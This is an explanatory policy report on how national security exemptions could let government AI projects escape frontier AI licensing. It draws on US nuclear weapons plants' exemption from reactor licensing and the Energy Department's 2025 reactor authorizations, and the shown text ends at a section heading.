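# National security exemptions and government AI projects outside domestic licensing

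## How licensing of frontier AI would work and how government projects fall outside it

A licensing regime for frontier AI is a law that forbids training, using or releasing certain AI models without prior government approval. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and lawmakers often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Supporters of licensing want a regulator to examine dangerous models before they do harm. Some also want the wait for approval to slow AI development.

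Governments also build and buy AI, and some of that work is military or secret. A national security exemption is any legal rule or definition that leaves defence, intelligence or other state security work outside a civilian regime. An exempt project is a government-run or government-directed AI project that the licensing regime does not bind. If such a project exists, licensing may stop companies from advancing while the state continues. The slowdown would then last only until the exempt project reached the level at which the companies stopped.

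As of December 2026, no United States law requires a licence for a frontier model, although Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes an unpublished federal framework as a "de facto" licensing system. Bills before Congress would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported in November that the bill was gaining support, though moderate Democrats had not yet committed to it.

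### What a licence would require

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) described an early version of frontier AI licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where other forms of regulation look inadequate, and noted that ordinary enforcement penalizes a breach only after it happens. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out a detailed procedure that borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

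Under Salvador's scheme, a company must obtain a training authorization before starting a training run above a set size. It tells the regulator what the model is, when training will take place and how it expects the model's capabilities to grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures. During monitored training, the company and the regulator draw up a "certification basis", which lists the requirements for legal deployment, and a plan of experiments to test each requirement. The company runs those experiments after training. The regulator, if satisfied with the results, issues a deployment card with the conditions of lawful use and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

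Frontier AI licensing can copy aviation's procedure more easily than the content of its safety requirements. Engineers know a great deal about how to test a wing. For AI, Salvador lists among the main obstacles that someone must still write a comprehensive set of requirements for a safe model and devise reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

An agency could not set up such a licensing scheme without new legislation from Congress, according to both *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) and LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, which surveys the US government's existing powers. *Governing AI R&D* also draws on drug approval and on the separate permits that American reactors need for construction and operation.

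### Training, internal use and release

A licence can apply when a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it to others. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing release was closest to how licensing works for other risky activities, but they doubted it would be enough. Thieves can steal a model or staff can leak it before release, and developers commonly use unreleased models inside the company, which blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it.

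The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues that never became law, shows this gap. It would have set up a review before deployment, and it defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore have trained a very large model and used it for its own research for a year without facing that review. The gap would be wider for a government agency, since an intelligence service may never want to release a model. Salvador lists unsanctioned internal use first among the challenges to his own design.

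A licence for training closes part of that gap, because the regulator sees the project before the model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governments to introduce this kind of licensing in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches. The Sanders and Casar bill would require firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). LawAI adds that a government could also intervene earlier, by tracking and licensing specialised chips.

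### Training computation and the 10^26 threshold

A regulator that wants to act before training needs a test it can apply before training. Capabilities are a poor candidate, because developers often discover what a model can do only once it is finished or even in public use. Computation is a better one. Training consists of running data through a model and correcting its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, after each batch. Every addition or multiplication along the way counts as one operation. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

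operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. In 2024, Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about that many operations.

The 2024 U.S. Senate bill, which used the threshold of 10^26 operations, defined a large data centre as one with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a site would take just under twelve days to reach the threshold at full speed, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of full speed. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would start at 10^25 (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*),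 so it would cover a new model of GPT-4's size.

Training computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. If a statute sets a fixed number of operations, models just under the limit become more capable every year. Measuring effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, accounts for this. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic advances would weaken the case for his proposals. The Sanders and Casar bill would let the new department change the threshold, which helps only if officials update it as algorithms improve.

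Training a model with more than 10^26 operations poses the same technical risk whether a defence ministry or a company does it, and only the wording of the law distinguishes the two.

### How approval slows a developer

Licensing can slow development by delay, by refusal or by a cap. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill illustrates delay. A new office in the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to review a model. If it prohibited deployment, the developer could have requested a second 90-day review, and the Secretary of Commerce would have had another 90 days to decide an appeal, for a total of roughly nine months in the worst case. The bill would have barred only models that the office had prohibited, and it left the timing of notices to regulations, so it was closer to a power to block than to a full licence. Delay can also happen without a statute. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing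 and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two leading American models went offline for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government.

The stage at which a company must wait for permission probably matters more than the length of the wait. A company that waits three months to release a model can train its next one in the meantime, so its models may keep improving almost as fast, though customers get each one later. A three-month wait before every training run is much harder to work around. Agencies may also take longer than the law intends, and Mark and Scher warn that bureaucratic timelines are poorly suited to the speed of AI progress.

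The same office could have gone further and prohibited deployment of a model if its developer had not sufficiently reduced its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released the model anyway would have faced up to ten years in prison. In September 2026, Senate negotiators returned to the idea of a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model's release removes the income from it and some of the reason to build the next one, but the model still exists and its developer may still be free to use it.

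A cap sets a level that no applicant may pass. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, proposes a permanent cap that would bar anyone from building a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It also proposes a temporary cap, under which work on models at or above 10^25 operations would stop immediately and resume only when the new department had staff and rules. A cap is the clearest case for thinking about exemptions because it holds companies at a known level. The time an exempt project needs to reach that level, called the lag, determines how long the cap can delay the frontier as a whole.

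### Four ways out of the regime

An exemption for government AI projects is easy to apply when civil servants train a model on government machines. It is harder to apply when a private company does the work under contract, because frontier AI developers and government contractors are often the same companies. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies negotiating secret safety measures with the White House while pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Licensing would bind these companies as developers, but an exemption might cover the work they do as contractors.

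**Exclusion by purpose.** A law can exclude AI made or used for defence or national security, whoever builds it, as the European Union's AI Act does. This is hard to apply when a company trains one general-purpose model and sells it to both an army and several banks, because the same training run serves both purposes. If the military purpose exempts the run, the company owns an unlicensed model that it can adapt for civilian customers. If the civilian purpose brings the run under the law, the army's model needs a licence despite the exclusion.

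**Exclusion of government bodies.** A licensing law can exempt named departments or their facilities. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train frontier models at heavily secured sites. Company engineers would presumably do much of the work, under government direction. The project would count as governmental if the law classified projects by who directs them or who owns the building, but as private if it classified them by who employs the engineers.

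Some laws would miss government projects without mentioning them, because they are written with commercial companies in mind. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would forbid deploying an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" unless the developer complies with the bill. This arguably wouldn't cover an agency that trains a model and keeps it for its own staff, but it probably would cover a contractor that sells the agency an identical model. The agency could then avoid the rule by building the model in-house, which the drafters may not have intended.

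Under **a waiver granted case by case**, the law applies to everyone, but a president, minister or regulator may exempt a particular project. If a company gets a waiver for a training run it carries out for an air force, its engineers can use the methods they learn in its next commercial model, and the company may also keep a copy of the trained model. The waiver can therefore benefit work that still needs a licence. Other powers could increase the company's advantage. The Defense Production Act, as LawAI describes it, lets the president require companies to put certain government contracts ahead of private ones, and some analysts have suggested using it to get chips for the government first. A contractor with both a waiver and a priority order would have permission and hardware that its licensed competitors lacked.

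### The reasons governments give

The United States does not license frontier AI, so American officials have had little occasion to defend an exemption. Their reasons have to be inferred from their general statements about military AI and from the bills.

Secrecy is the most direct reason government projects would fall outside licensing. An applicant under a scheme like Salvador's would disclose what it is building, its timetable and the abilities it expects, and for an intelligence agency each of these may be classified. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, which Singh (2026) discusses in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, came with a classified annex. Lawmakers have also taken account of secrecy in civilian proposals. According to CongressDocket's summary, S. 2938 includes classified testing of advanced systems at the Energy Department.

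The same memorandum calls for military systems whose components can be replaced "at commercial velocity", and a 90-day review of each new model would be too slow for that.

The argument from command authority is as much constitutional as practical. Armed forces answer to a chain of command that ends with an elected leader, and a civilian regulator that could refuse a licence could veto a military capability. Defence officials tend to see themselves as having authority over civilian organisations. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, promised in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* to use executive powers to check companies that did not cooperate with the government.

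Competition with foreign rivals is another argument for exempting government projects from licensing. President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and that the United States led China and would keep its lead, Roll Call reported. On this view, a government that made its own defence projects wait for a licence would lose time to states that did not. Some supporters of regulation make the argument too. Romney and his colleagues wrote into their bill that American industry should keep an advantage over foreign adversaries.

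### Five questions for comparing exemptions

The licensing regimes for nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight all exclude some government work, and lawmakers have begun to make similar distinctions for AI. These cases can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who is exempt? The answer may be a purpose, a list of agencies, or whoever the definitions happen to miss.
2. Who decides that a project qualifies? An agency that classifies its own projects has more freedom than one that must persuade a regulator or a court.
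3. Does the exemption cover contractors? If it does, a company may be able to move its most advanced work under a government contract.
4. What oversight replaces the licence? Sometimes another body inspects the work. Sometimes the agency that runs the activity also sets and enforces its safety rules, an arrangement known as self-regulation.
5. Did the exempt work slow? Budgets, accidents and internal rules can hold back a government programme that needs no licence, and a programme with money and urgency behind it may speed up while its civilian counterpart waits.

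## Nuclear weapons work outside civilian reactor licensing in the United States

Since 1954, American companies have needed a federal licence to build a nuclear reactor. The plants that made the country's nuclear weapons have not needed one, although private companies ran most of them under government contracts. This arrangement provides more than seventy years of evidence about what happens when no outside body licenses such work.

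### The state monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made nuclear energy a government monopoly in the United States. It created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the "exclusive owner" of every plant that could make enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission also owned the plutonium and enriched uranium, whoever held them. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons or for making bomb material.

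The 1946 Act provided for licences, but this had almost no practical effect. Before licensing any industrial use, the Commission had to report on it to Congress and then wait ninety days while Congress was in session. It also could not license an activity that produced bomb material as a by-product, with exceptions for research and for its own production system. A reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel always makes some plutonium, so a private nuclear power station was practically impossible.

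The Atomic Energy Commission needed no licence for its own weapons work, but it did need the president's "express consent and direction", renewed at least once a year. The president also set the yearly quantity of bomb material. These powers gave an elected leader control over the size of the programme, but no direct control over its safety.

The Commission could hire companies to run its plants. Under the 1946 Act, each production contract had to require the company to report on its work, accept frequent inspections by Commission staff and follow the Commission's safety rules. The Commission was therefore responsible for inspecting the safety of the same contractors it relied on for plutonium. It regulated itself from the start, eight years before a civilian licensing regime existed.

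### What the 1954 Act licensed and what it left out

By 1954 Congress wanted private industry to build reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* listed "widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy among its purposes. Section 101 made it unlawful to build, own or transfer a "utilization or production facility" without a licence. A utilization facility is usually a reactor, and a production facility makes or separates plutonium or enriched uranium. Applicants for a commercial licence had to show that they could meet the Commission's safety standards and agree to share technical information with it. A licence lasted at most forty years.

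Several provisions exempt weapons work. Section 101 applies "except as provided in section 91", which authorises the Commission to do military research and produce weapons with the president's yearly consent. Under the same section, the president can let the Defense Department make or acquire weapons, or reactors "for military purposes", such as those in submarines. The definition of a utilization facility also excludes atomic weapons.

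Section 110 exempts contractors from needing a licence to process nuclear material, or to build or operate facilities, "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The work must be done under a contract with the government. The words "for the account of" suggest that it must also be on the government's behalf and at its expense, though the Act does not define them. A separate clause covers military reactors authorised under section 91, including their use by a Defense Department contractor. Both clauses remain almost unchanged in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, and since 2025 the government has relied on them for privately developed reactors.

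The exemption applies to the contract rather than to the company. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for nearly two decades without a licence. During those years it also sold power reactors to utilities that did need a licence. Its engineers could use what they learned at Hanford in commercial work, subject to the secrecy rules.

Government ownership alone does not exempt a reactor from licensing. The 1954 Act imposed its duties on any "person", a term that covered every "Government agency other than the Commission". The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that the federal government owns, therefore operates licensed reactors. In 1985 all five of its working reactors entered what the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* calls a "regulatory forced outage". Two restarted in 1988, one in 1991 and one in 1995, and the fifth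 was still idle in 2003. A civilian regulator can evidently hold a state-owned project to its rules for years if the statute covers the project.

The president consented to a weapons project and the Commission signed the contract, and nobody outside the executive branch had to agree that the project qualified. Emergency powers applied only to licence holders. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, section 108 let the Commission suspend any licence and take over a licensed reactor.

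### One agency as promoter, regulator and weapons maker

Congress had set up the Commission both to launch civilian nuclear power and to regulate it, as Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* recounts. These jobs conflicted because the Commission had to judge the safety of projects it had encouraged. By the early 1960s, commercial reactors were running over budget and coal was cheap. The Commission responded in 1962 with a new round of incentives, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, and utilities announced three large reactors. One of them, at Malibu in California, was close to an earthquake fault, and its backers eventually abandoned it.

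Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the laboratories and weapons plants went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Civilian reactors now had a regulator that did not promote them, but the agency that ran the weapons plants still supervised itself. A clause in the U.S. Code expressly preserves the Administration's functions "relating to the safe operation of all facilities" under its jurisdiction.

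Section 202 of the 1974 Act does give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over a few of the Energy Department's own facilities, "notwithstanding the exclusions" in the first part of section 110. The original list had four entries:

- demonstration fast breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, if they feed a utility's grid or serve to show that the design is commercially suitable;
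- other new demonstration reactors used in either of those ways;
- stores mainly for high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities;
- sites for long-term storage of the Department's own high-level waste, except those used for research and development.

The list does not include weapons factories or reactors that make plutonium for bombs. The first two entries depend on what a reactor is for. The Department can run an experimental reactor under its own rules, but it needs a licence if it runs the reactor to prove a commercial design. Congress set this limit evidently because it worried that the exemption would extend into the civilian market.

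Congress added a fifth entry in 1998, for a plant that would turn plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors. To do so, it had to set aside an earlier law that barred the Energy Department from spending money on Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing of defence facilities. That ban effectively prevented the department from applying for such licences, even voluntarily.

### Warheads and reactors, 1954 to 1989

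The government has declassified the size of its nuclear arsenal for every year since 1945. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the early figures, and its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives those from 1962 onwards. The table lists them beside the Energy Information Administration's figures for power reactors.

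| Year | Warheads in the stockpile | Reactors ordered that year | Orders cancelled that year | Operable reactors at year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| 1973 | 27,835 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1982 | 22,886 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 0 | 0 | 111 |

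The arsenal grew more than eighteenfold in the thirteen years after the 1954 Act. In 1960, the weapons plants built at least 7,178 warheads, nearly twenty a day. The licensed industry had a later and shorter boom. Utilities ordered 129 reactors between 1971 and 1974, 13 in the next four years, and none from 1979 to 2003. They cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors ordered by 2003.

The US nuclear arsenal grew fastest in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when civilian reactors were too expensive to attract many orders under any rules. When reactor orders collapsed after 1974, the arsenal was shrinking too. These dates do not fit the view that the exempt weapons programme grew quickly while licensing held back civilian reactors.

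Regulators also continued to approve new plants, issuing 69 construction permits from 1974 to 1978, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*, while utilities cancelled 46 orders. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributed the delays to worsening finances and lower forecasts of electricity demand. Power Magazine's *Abandoned Nuclear Power Projects* adds competition from coal, difficulties with state certification and, later, the public reaction to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

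Licensing probably still caused some of the damage. New safety requirements made plants slower and costlier to build, and utilities had to pay interest on half-finished reactors during the delays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no full-power operating licences in 1979, the year of the accident, and only two in 1980. But the pause was short. The commission issued more than forty others during the 1980s, and the number of operable reactors kept rising until 1990. The order and cancellation figures cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of high interest rates or weak demand.

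Warhead counts are also an awkward measure of progress. They leave out how powerful the weapons were, and the arsenal's total explosive yield peaked around 1960, seven years before the number of warheads did. They don't measure research either, and the count can fall while designers replace old weapons with better ones.

Military demand explains much of the growth. James Gavin, the US Army's head of research and development, told a congressional committee in 1956 and 1957 that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The whole country had 5,543 at the end of 1957. The arsenal peaked at about a fifth of the Army's figure, so someone other than a licensing agency was refusing requests.

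The figures support the narrower conclusion that civilian licensing did not limit the arsenal, which rose and fell with military demand, money and presidential decisions. The figures do not establish how many warheads the government would have built if it had needed a licence for each plant. AI also differs in an important way, because an exempt project could train the same model that a company had to give up, whereas a weapons plant did not replace a power station that a utility cancelled.

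### Hanford, Rocky Flats and Fernald

Self-regulation produced the weapons that the government wanted. It also left some of the most contaminated land in the United States.

Hanford made plutonium for the first atomic test and the Nagasaki bomb, and kept producing it until 1987. Its operators put about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste into 177 underground tanks, and roughly a third of the tanks are known or suspected to have leaked. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret military experiment called the Green Run, which the public learned about only in 1986. The Energy Department estimated in 2022 that the remaining clean-up would cost about $300 billion to $640 billion.

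Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of warheads. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and leaking drums contaminated soil around the plant. The clean-up ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion. Fernald, near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the weapons programme. In the mid-1980s its neighbours learned that it had released uranium dust into the air and contaminated nearby wells. The government settled their lawsuit for $78 million in 1989. The clean-up of the site ended in 2006 and cost about $4.4 billion.

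The missing licence does not explain all of this. Much of Hanford's worst waste dates from the 1940s and early 1950s, when the government was in a hurry and there were no civilian standards to apply. Licensing did not always prevent such damage either. From 1966 to 1972, a commercial plant at West Valley, New York, recovered plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Cleaning up the site had cost taxpayers about $3 billion by 2020.

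Hanford's N Reactor is a better test of self-regulation because it did the same job as a licensed plant. It made plutonium for weapons but also supplied steam for electricity, so the Energy Information Administration counts it among the country's power reactors. The exemption meant a lower standard of protection for people living nearby, because the reactor had no containment building, the heavy structure that American utilities had to put around their reactors to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The Department kept running it until January 1987, nine months after the Chernobyl disaster drew attention to its design.

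Secrecy made such problems harder to correct. Neighbours could not object to releases they did not know about, and Congress depended largely on the agency for its information. Licensed reactors had accidents too, but their owners had to file safety documents and face public hearings, which critics could use to challenge them.

### What did restrain weapons work

The government made the first large cuts in production because it judged that it had enough plutonium and enriched uranium. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would shut down four plutonium reactors and reduce its production of enriched uranium by a quarter. By 1971 eight of Hanford's nine reactors had closed. The 1946 Act had introduced a yearly presidential decision on production, which proved an effective way to limit it once a president wanted to.

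Treaties limited little beyond what they specifically covered. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States moved its testing underground, and its arsenal grew by another 3,000 warheads before it peaked. Later agreements had more effect on warhead numbers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The United States' Nuclear Inventory* (2020) credits both arms control agreements and unilateral reductions for the smaller modern stockpile. The steepest fall was from 19,008 warheads in 1991 to 13,708 in 1992. It came after President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral withdrawals of short-range weapons in September 1991, and before the first START treaty, which cut long-range weapons, took effect in 1994. The end of the Cold War had made such cuts politically easy.

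Congress could also withhold money, whether or not the work was exempt from licensing, and it could impose or remove such limits quickly. In 1993 it barred the Defense Department from spending funds to prepare an underground test of weapon effects unless a 1992 law on nuclear testing permitted the test, according to notes in the U.S. Code. It also restricted research on low-yield nuclear weapons, then repealed that restriction ten years later.

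A lawsuit brought the weapons plants under environmental law. In 1983 the Energy Department disclosed that its Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost or could not account for more than two million pounds of mercury. Two environmental groups sued. In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* (*LEAF v. Hodel*, 1984), the Department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted Y-12 from the federal hazardous waste law. A federal judge held that the waste law applied because following it was not inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and that the plant was also discharging pollutants without the permits required by the Clean Water Act.

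The ruling established that being exempt from reactor licensing did not make weapons sites exempt from every other law, and it opened them to inspection by state and federal environmental officials. It did not give anyone power over nuclear safety or weapons production. Enforcement of the environmental laws remained uneven. In 1992, in a case about Fernald, the Supreme Court decided that Ohio could not fine the federal government for past violations of the water and waste laws. Congress changed the waste law later that year to allow such fines.

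On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Energy Department's Rocky Flats plant with a search warrant, on suspicion of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The department had suspended plutonium work at the plant in late 1989, intending to restart it after safety improvements, but never did because in January 1992 President Bush cancelled the warhead that the plant was meant to supply. Rocky Flats had been able to make more than a thousand plutonium cores a year, while the statutory target for the plants replacing it is 80 a year.

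By then the reactors had stopped as well. The N Reactor never reopened after January 1987, and in 1988 the Department shut down the last working production reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, over safety problems. These closures resulted from decades of neglected safety, and no licensing agency had the authority to order them. They left the country without a source of new tritium, a gas that boosts the power of warheads and decays by about half every twelve years. The effect on the arsenal was modest because the government could recover tritium from the thousands of warheads it was retiring.

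### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress responded to the failures of the 1980s by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and a technical staff with access to classified work. The Board reviews the Energy Department's safety standards, examines the design of new defence facilities and investigates accidents. It can hold hearings and demand documents.

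The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who normally has 45 days to accept or reject each one in public. If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, he or she must produce a plan for carrying it out. If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides what to do. The Board cannot grant or refuse a licence, impose a fine or order a plant to close. It does not oversee naval reactors or the safety of the weapons themselves.

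These recommendations get more force from publicity than from the statute, because a Secretary who rejects a safety warning will have to explain the decision if an accident follows. In 1994 the Board warned about plutonium solutions and scraps that had been left in tanks, pipes and ageing containers since production stopped, and the Department accepted its recommendation for a programme to make them safe.

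The arrangement works only if the Board can get information. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the Board's access to facilities and staff, so Congress strengthened the Board's legal right of access the following year. An adviser with technical staff on site can notice problems that an outside licensing agency would miss, which is a reason to create a similar board for government AI projects. But an advisory board can do little to stop a department that is determined to proceed.

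### The plan for outside regulation in the 1990s

Proposals to go further than the Board had a precedent. A note in the U.S. Code records that in 1978 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study extending its authority to more of the federal government's radioactive waste sites. The exclusions for weapons work stayed in place, but the end of the Cold War weakened the case for them, because production had largely stopped and much of the remaining work was clean-up, which was neither very secret nor urgent for defence.

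Hazel O'Leary, Secretary of Energy under President Bill Clinton, set up an advisory committee on external regulation in January 1995. That December, the committee concluded that outside bodies should regulate essentially all aspects of safety at the Department's nuclear facilities, and that either the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a restructured Safety Board could take over nuclear safety. A year later, O'Leary announced that she would seek legislation to move the facilities under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in stages over about ten years.

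Starting in 1997, the two agencies tested the idea at three sites, none of them a weapons factory: a research laboratory in Berkeley, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge and a storage basin for used fuel at Savannah River. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that it could regulate such sites without requiring many changes. The Energy Department, under a new Secretary, Bill Richardson, doubted that the benefits would justify the cost and told Congress in 1999 that it would not pursue the transfer.

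The Safety Board also opposed the plan. In 1998 it advised Congress against outside licensing of defence facilities, arguing that its own oversight already worked and that licensing would add expense without much gain in safety. The Board had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its practical objection was reasonable. Many of the plants were forty years old, and their owner could not have shown that they met rules written for modern commercial reactors. A regulator would have had to grant the plants broad exemptions or close them.

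Lawmakers then became more concerned about espionage than about safety oversight. In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen warhead designs from Los Alamos, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency inside the Energy Department, to run the weapons programme. In a U.S. Code edition printed in March 2026, section 202 has the same five entries it had in 1998, and weapons production is not among them.

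## Private reactors built under Energy Department and Army authority since 2025

Since 2025 the Energy Department has used the 1954 contract exemption to let companies build reactors of their own design, with their own money, without a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence. Congress wrote the exemption with government work in mind. President Trump reinterpreted it in an executive order, without an amendment from Congress, and the Department signed contracts based on the new interpretation. Five of these reactors started up in the summer of 2026.

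### The executive orders of May 2025

Trump signed four orders on nuclear energy on May 23, 2025, including Executive Order 14301 on test reactors, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). Under a 1974 rule, the Department needs a licence to prove a commercial design. Trump found that the test reactors would instead be for research, which needs no licence. He reasoned that America had almost no advanced reactors, so anyone testing one under the Department's supervision would still be establishing whether the technology worked at all.

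Under the order, a reactor qualifies only if the Department exercises "sufficient control" over it and it does not produce commercial electric power. Reactors built "under contract with and for the account of" the Department qualify.

Research and commercial demonstration are hard to separate here. The Department of Energy describes the programme on its website as a pathway for "advanced reactor demonstration to fast-track commercial licensing". A company that tests a reactor in order to sell copies clearly wants to show that the design is commercially suitable. A court might still accept the president's finding, since a prototype can serve both purposes.

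The words "for the account of" have moved even further from their apparent meaning. At Hanford, the government paid for plutonium it wanted. Nuclear News' *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025) explained that companies in the new programme must use their own money and sites. "This is not a funding opportunity," a senior Department official told industry executives in June 2025, according to Brumfiel's NPR investigation, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The Department was offering authorization. Companies can now choose their regulator by signing the kind of contract the government once used to buy reactors.

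Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), widens the exemption on the basis of a reactor's purpose. It directs the Energy Secretary to use "all available legal authorities" to approve privately funded reactors at the Department's sites, including reactors that power AI infrastructure. The first reactor should be operating within 30 months, by late November 2027. The Secretary must also start designating AI data centres that are located at the Department's facilities, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defence facilities where appropriate. A data centre with commercial customers could therefore gain a defence status that helps justify the reactor beside it.

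The same order promises at least 20 metric tons of specially enriched uranium for private projects that the Department regulates at its sites, so a company that takes this route may both save time and get fuel. The Department has since applied the contract wording to private fuel factories, so those in its programme don't need a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence either, according to Nuclear News' *Test reactor fuel fabrication will be fast-tracked by DOE*.

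### How a company gets authorization

The Department chose eleven projects from ten companies for its Reactor Pilot Program in August 2025. Applicants had to show a mature design, a plan for obtaining fuel, enough money and readiness to build. Groom (2025), in *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants*, described the rest of the procedure to staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

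1. The company signs a contract with the Department and a safety design agreement, which settles the safety requirements and the engineering codes that apply.
2. When the design is about half complete, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis. The Department's approval guides further design and purchasing.
3. The company submits a final safety analysis that covers the facility as built, including any changes it made during construction.
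4. A Department team checks the equipment, procedures and staff training, and the Department evaluates security and emergency plans. If the results are satisfactory, it approves start-up.
5. The company tests the reactor in stages and cannot pass certain "hold points" until it has completed the required tests.

The Department aims to review the safety agreement and each of the two analyses within 45 days of accepting them, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a non-profit that supports nuclear power. If it meets every target, these reviews take about four and a half months in total. In most areas the company can replace the Department's requirements with equivalent industry or Nuclear Regulatory Commission standards, or with standards the company has written itself if the Department agrees.

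Radiant, one of the ten companies, has completed most of these steps for Kaleidos, a one-megawatt reactor that fits in a shipping container. The Department approved its preliminary analysis in February 2026 and its final analysis in October. World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026) reported that by December 7 Radiant had permission to start the reactor and had loaded about half the fuel.

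The pilot programme was supposedly a single round, but other companies wanted to use the same route. In April 2026 the Department chose the first four projects for a successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Nuclear News' *Second round of Launch Pad selections includes eight newcomers* (2026) reports 13 more in August, some of them for fuel. Developers can now apply at any time. They can contract with the Department directly or make an agreement with Battelle Energy Alliance, the company that runs Idaho National Laboratory for the Department, according to the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*. An agreement between two private companies can therefore lead to a reactor being built outside ordinary licensing, though the Department must still authorize it.

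### The deadline of July 4, 2026

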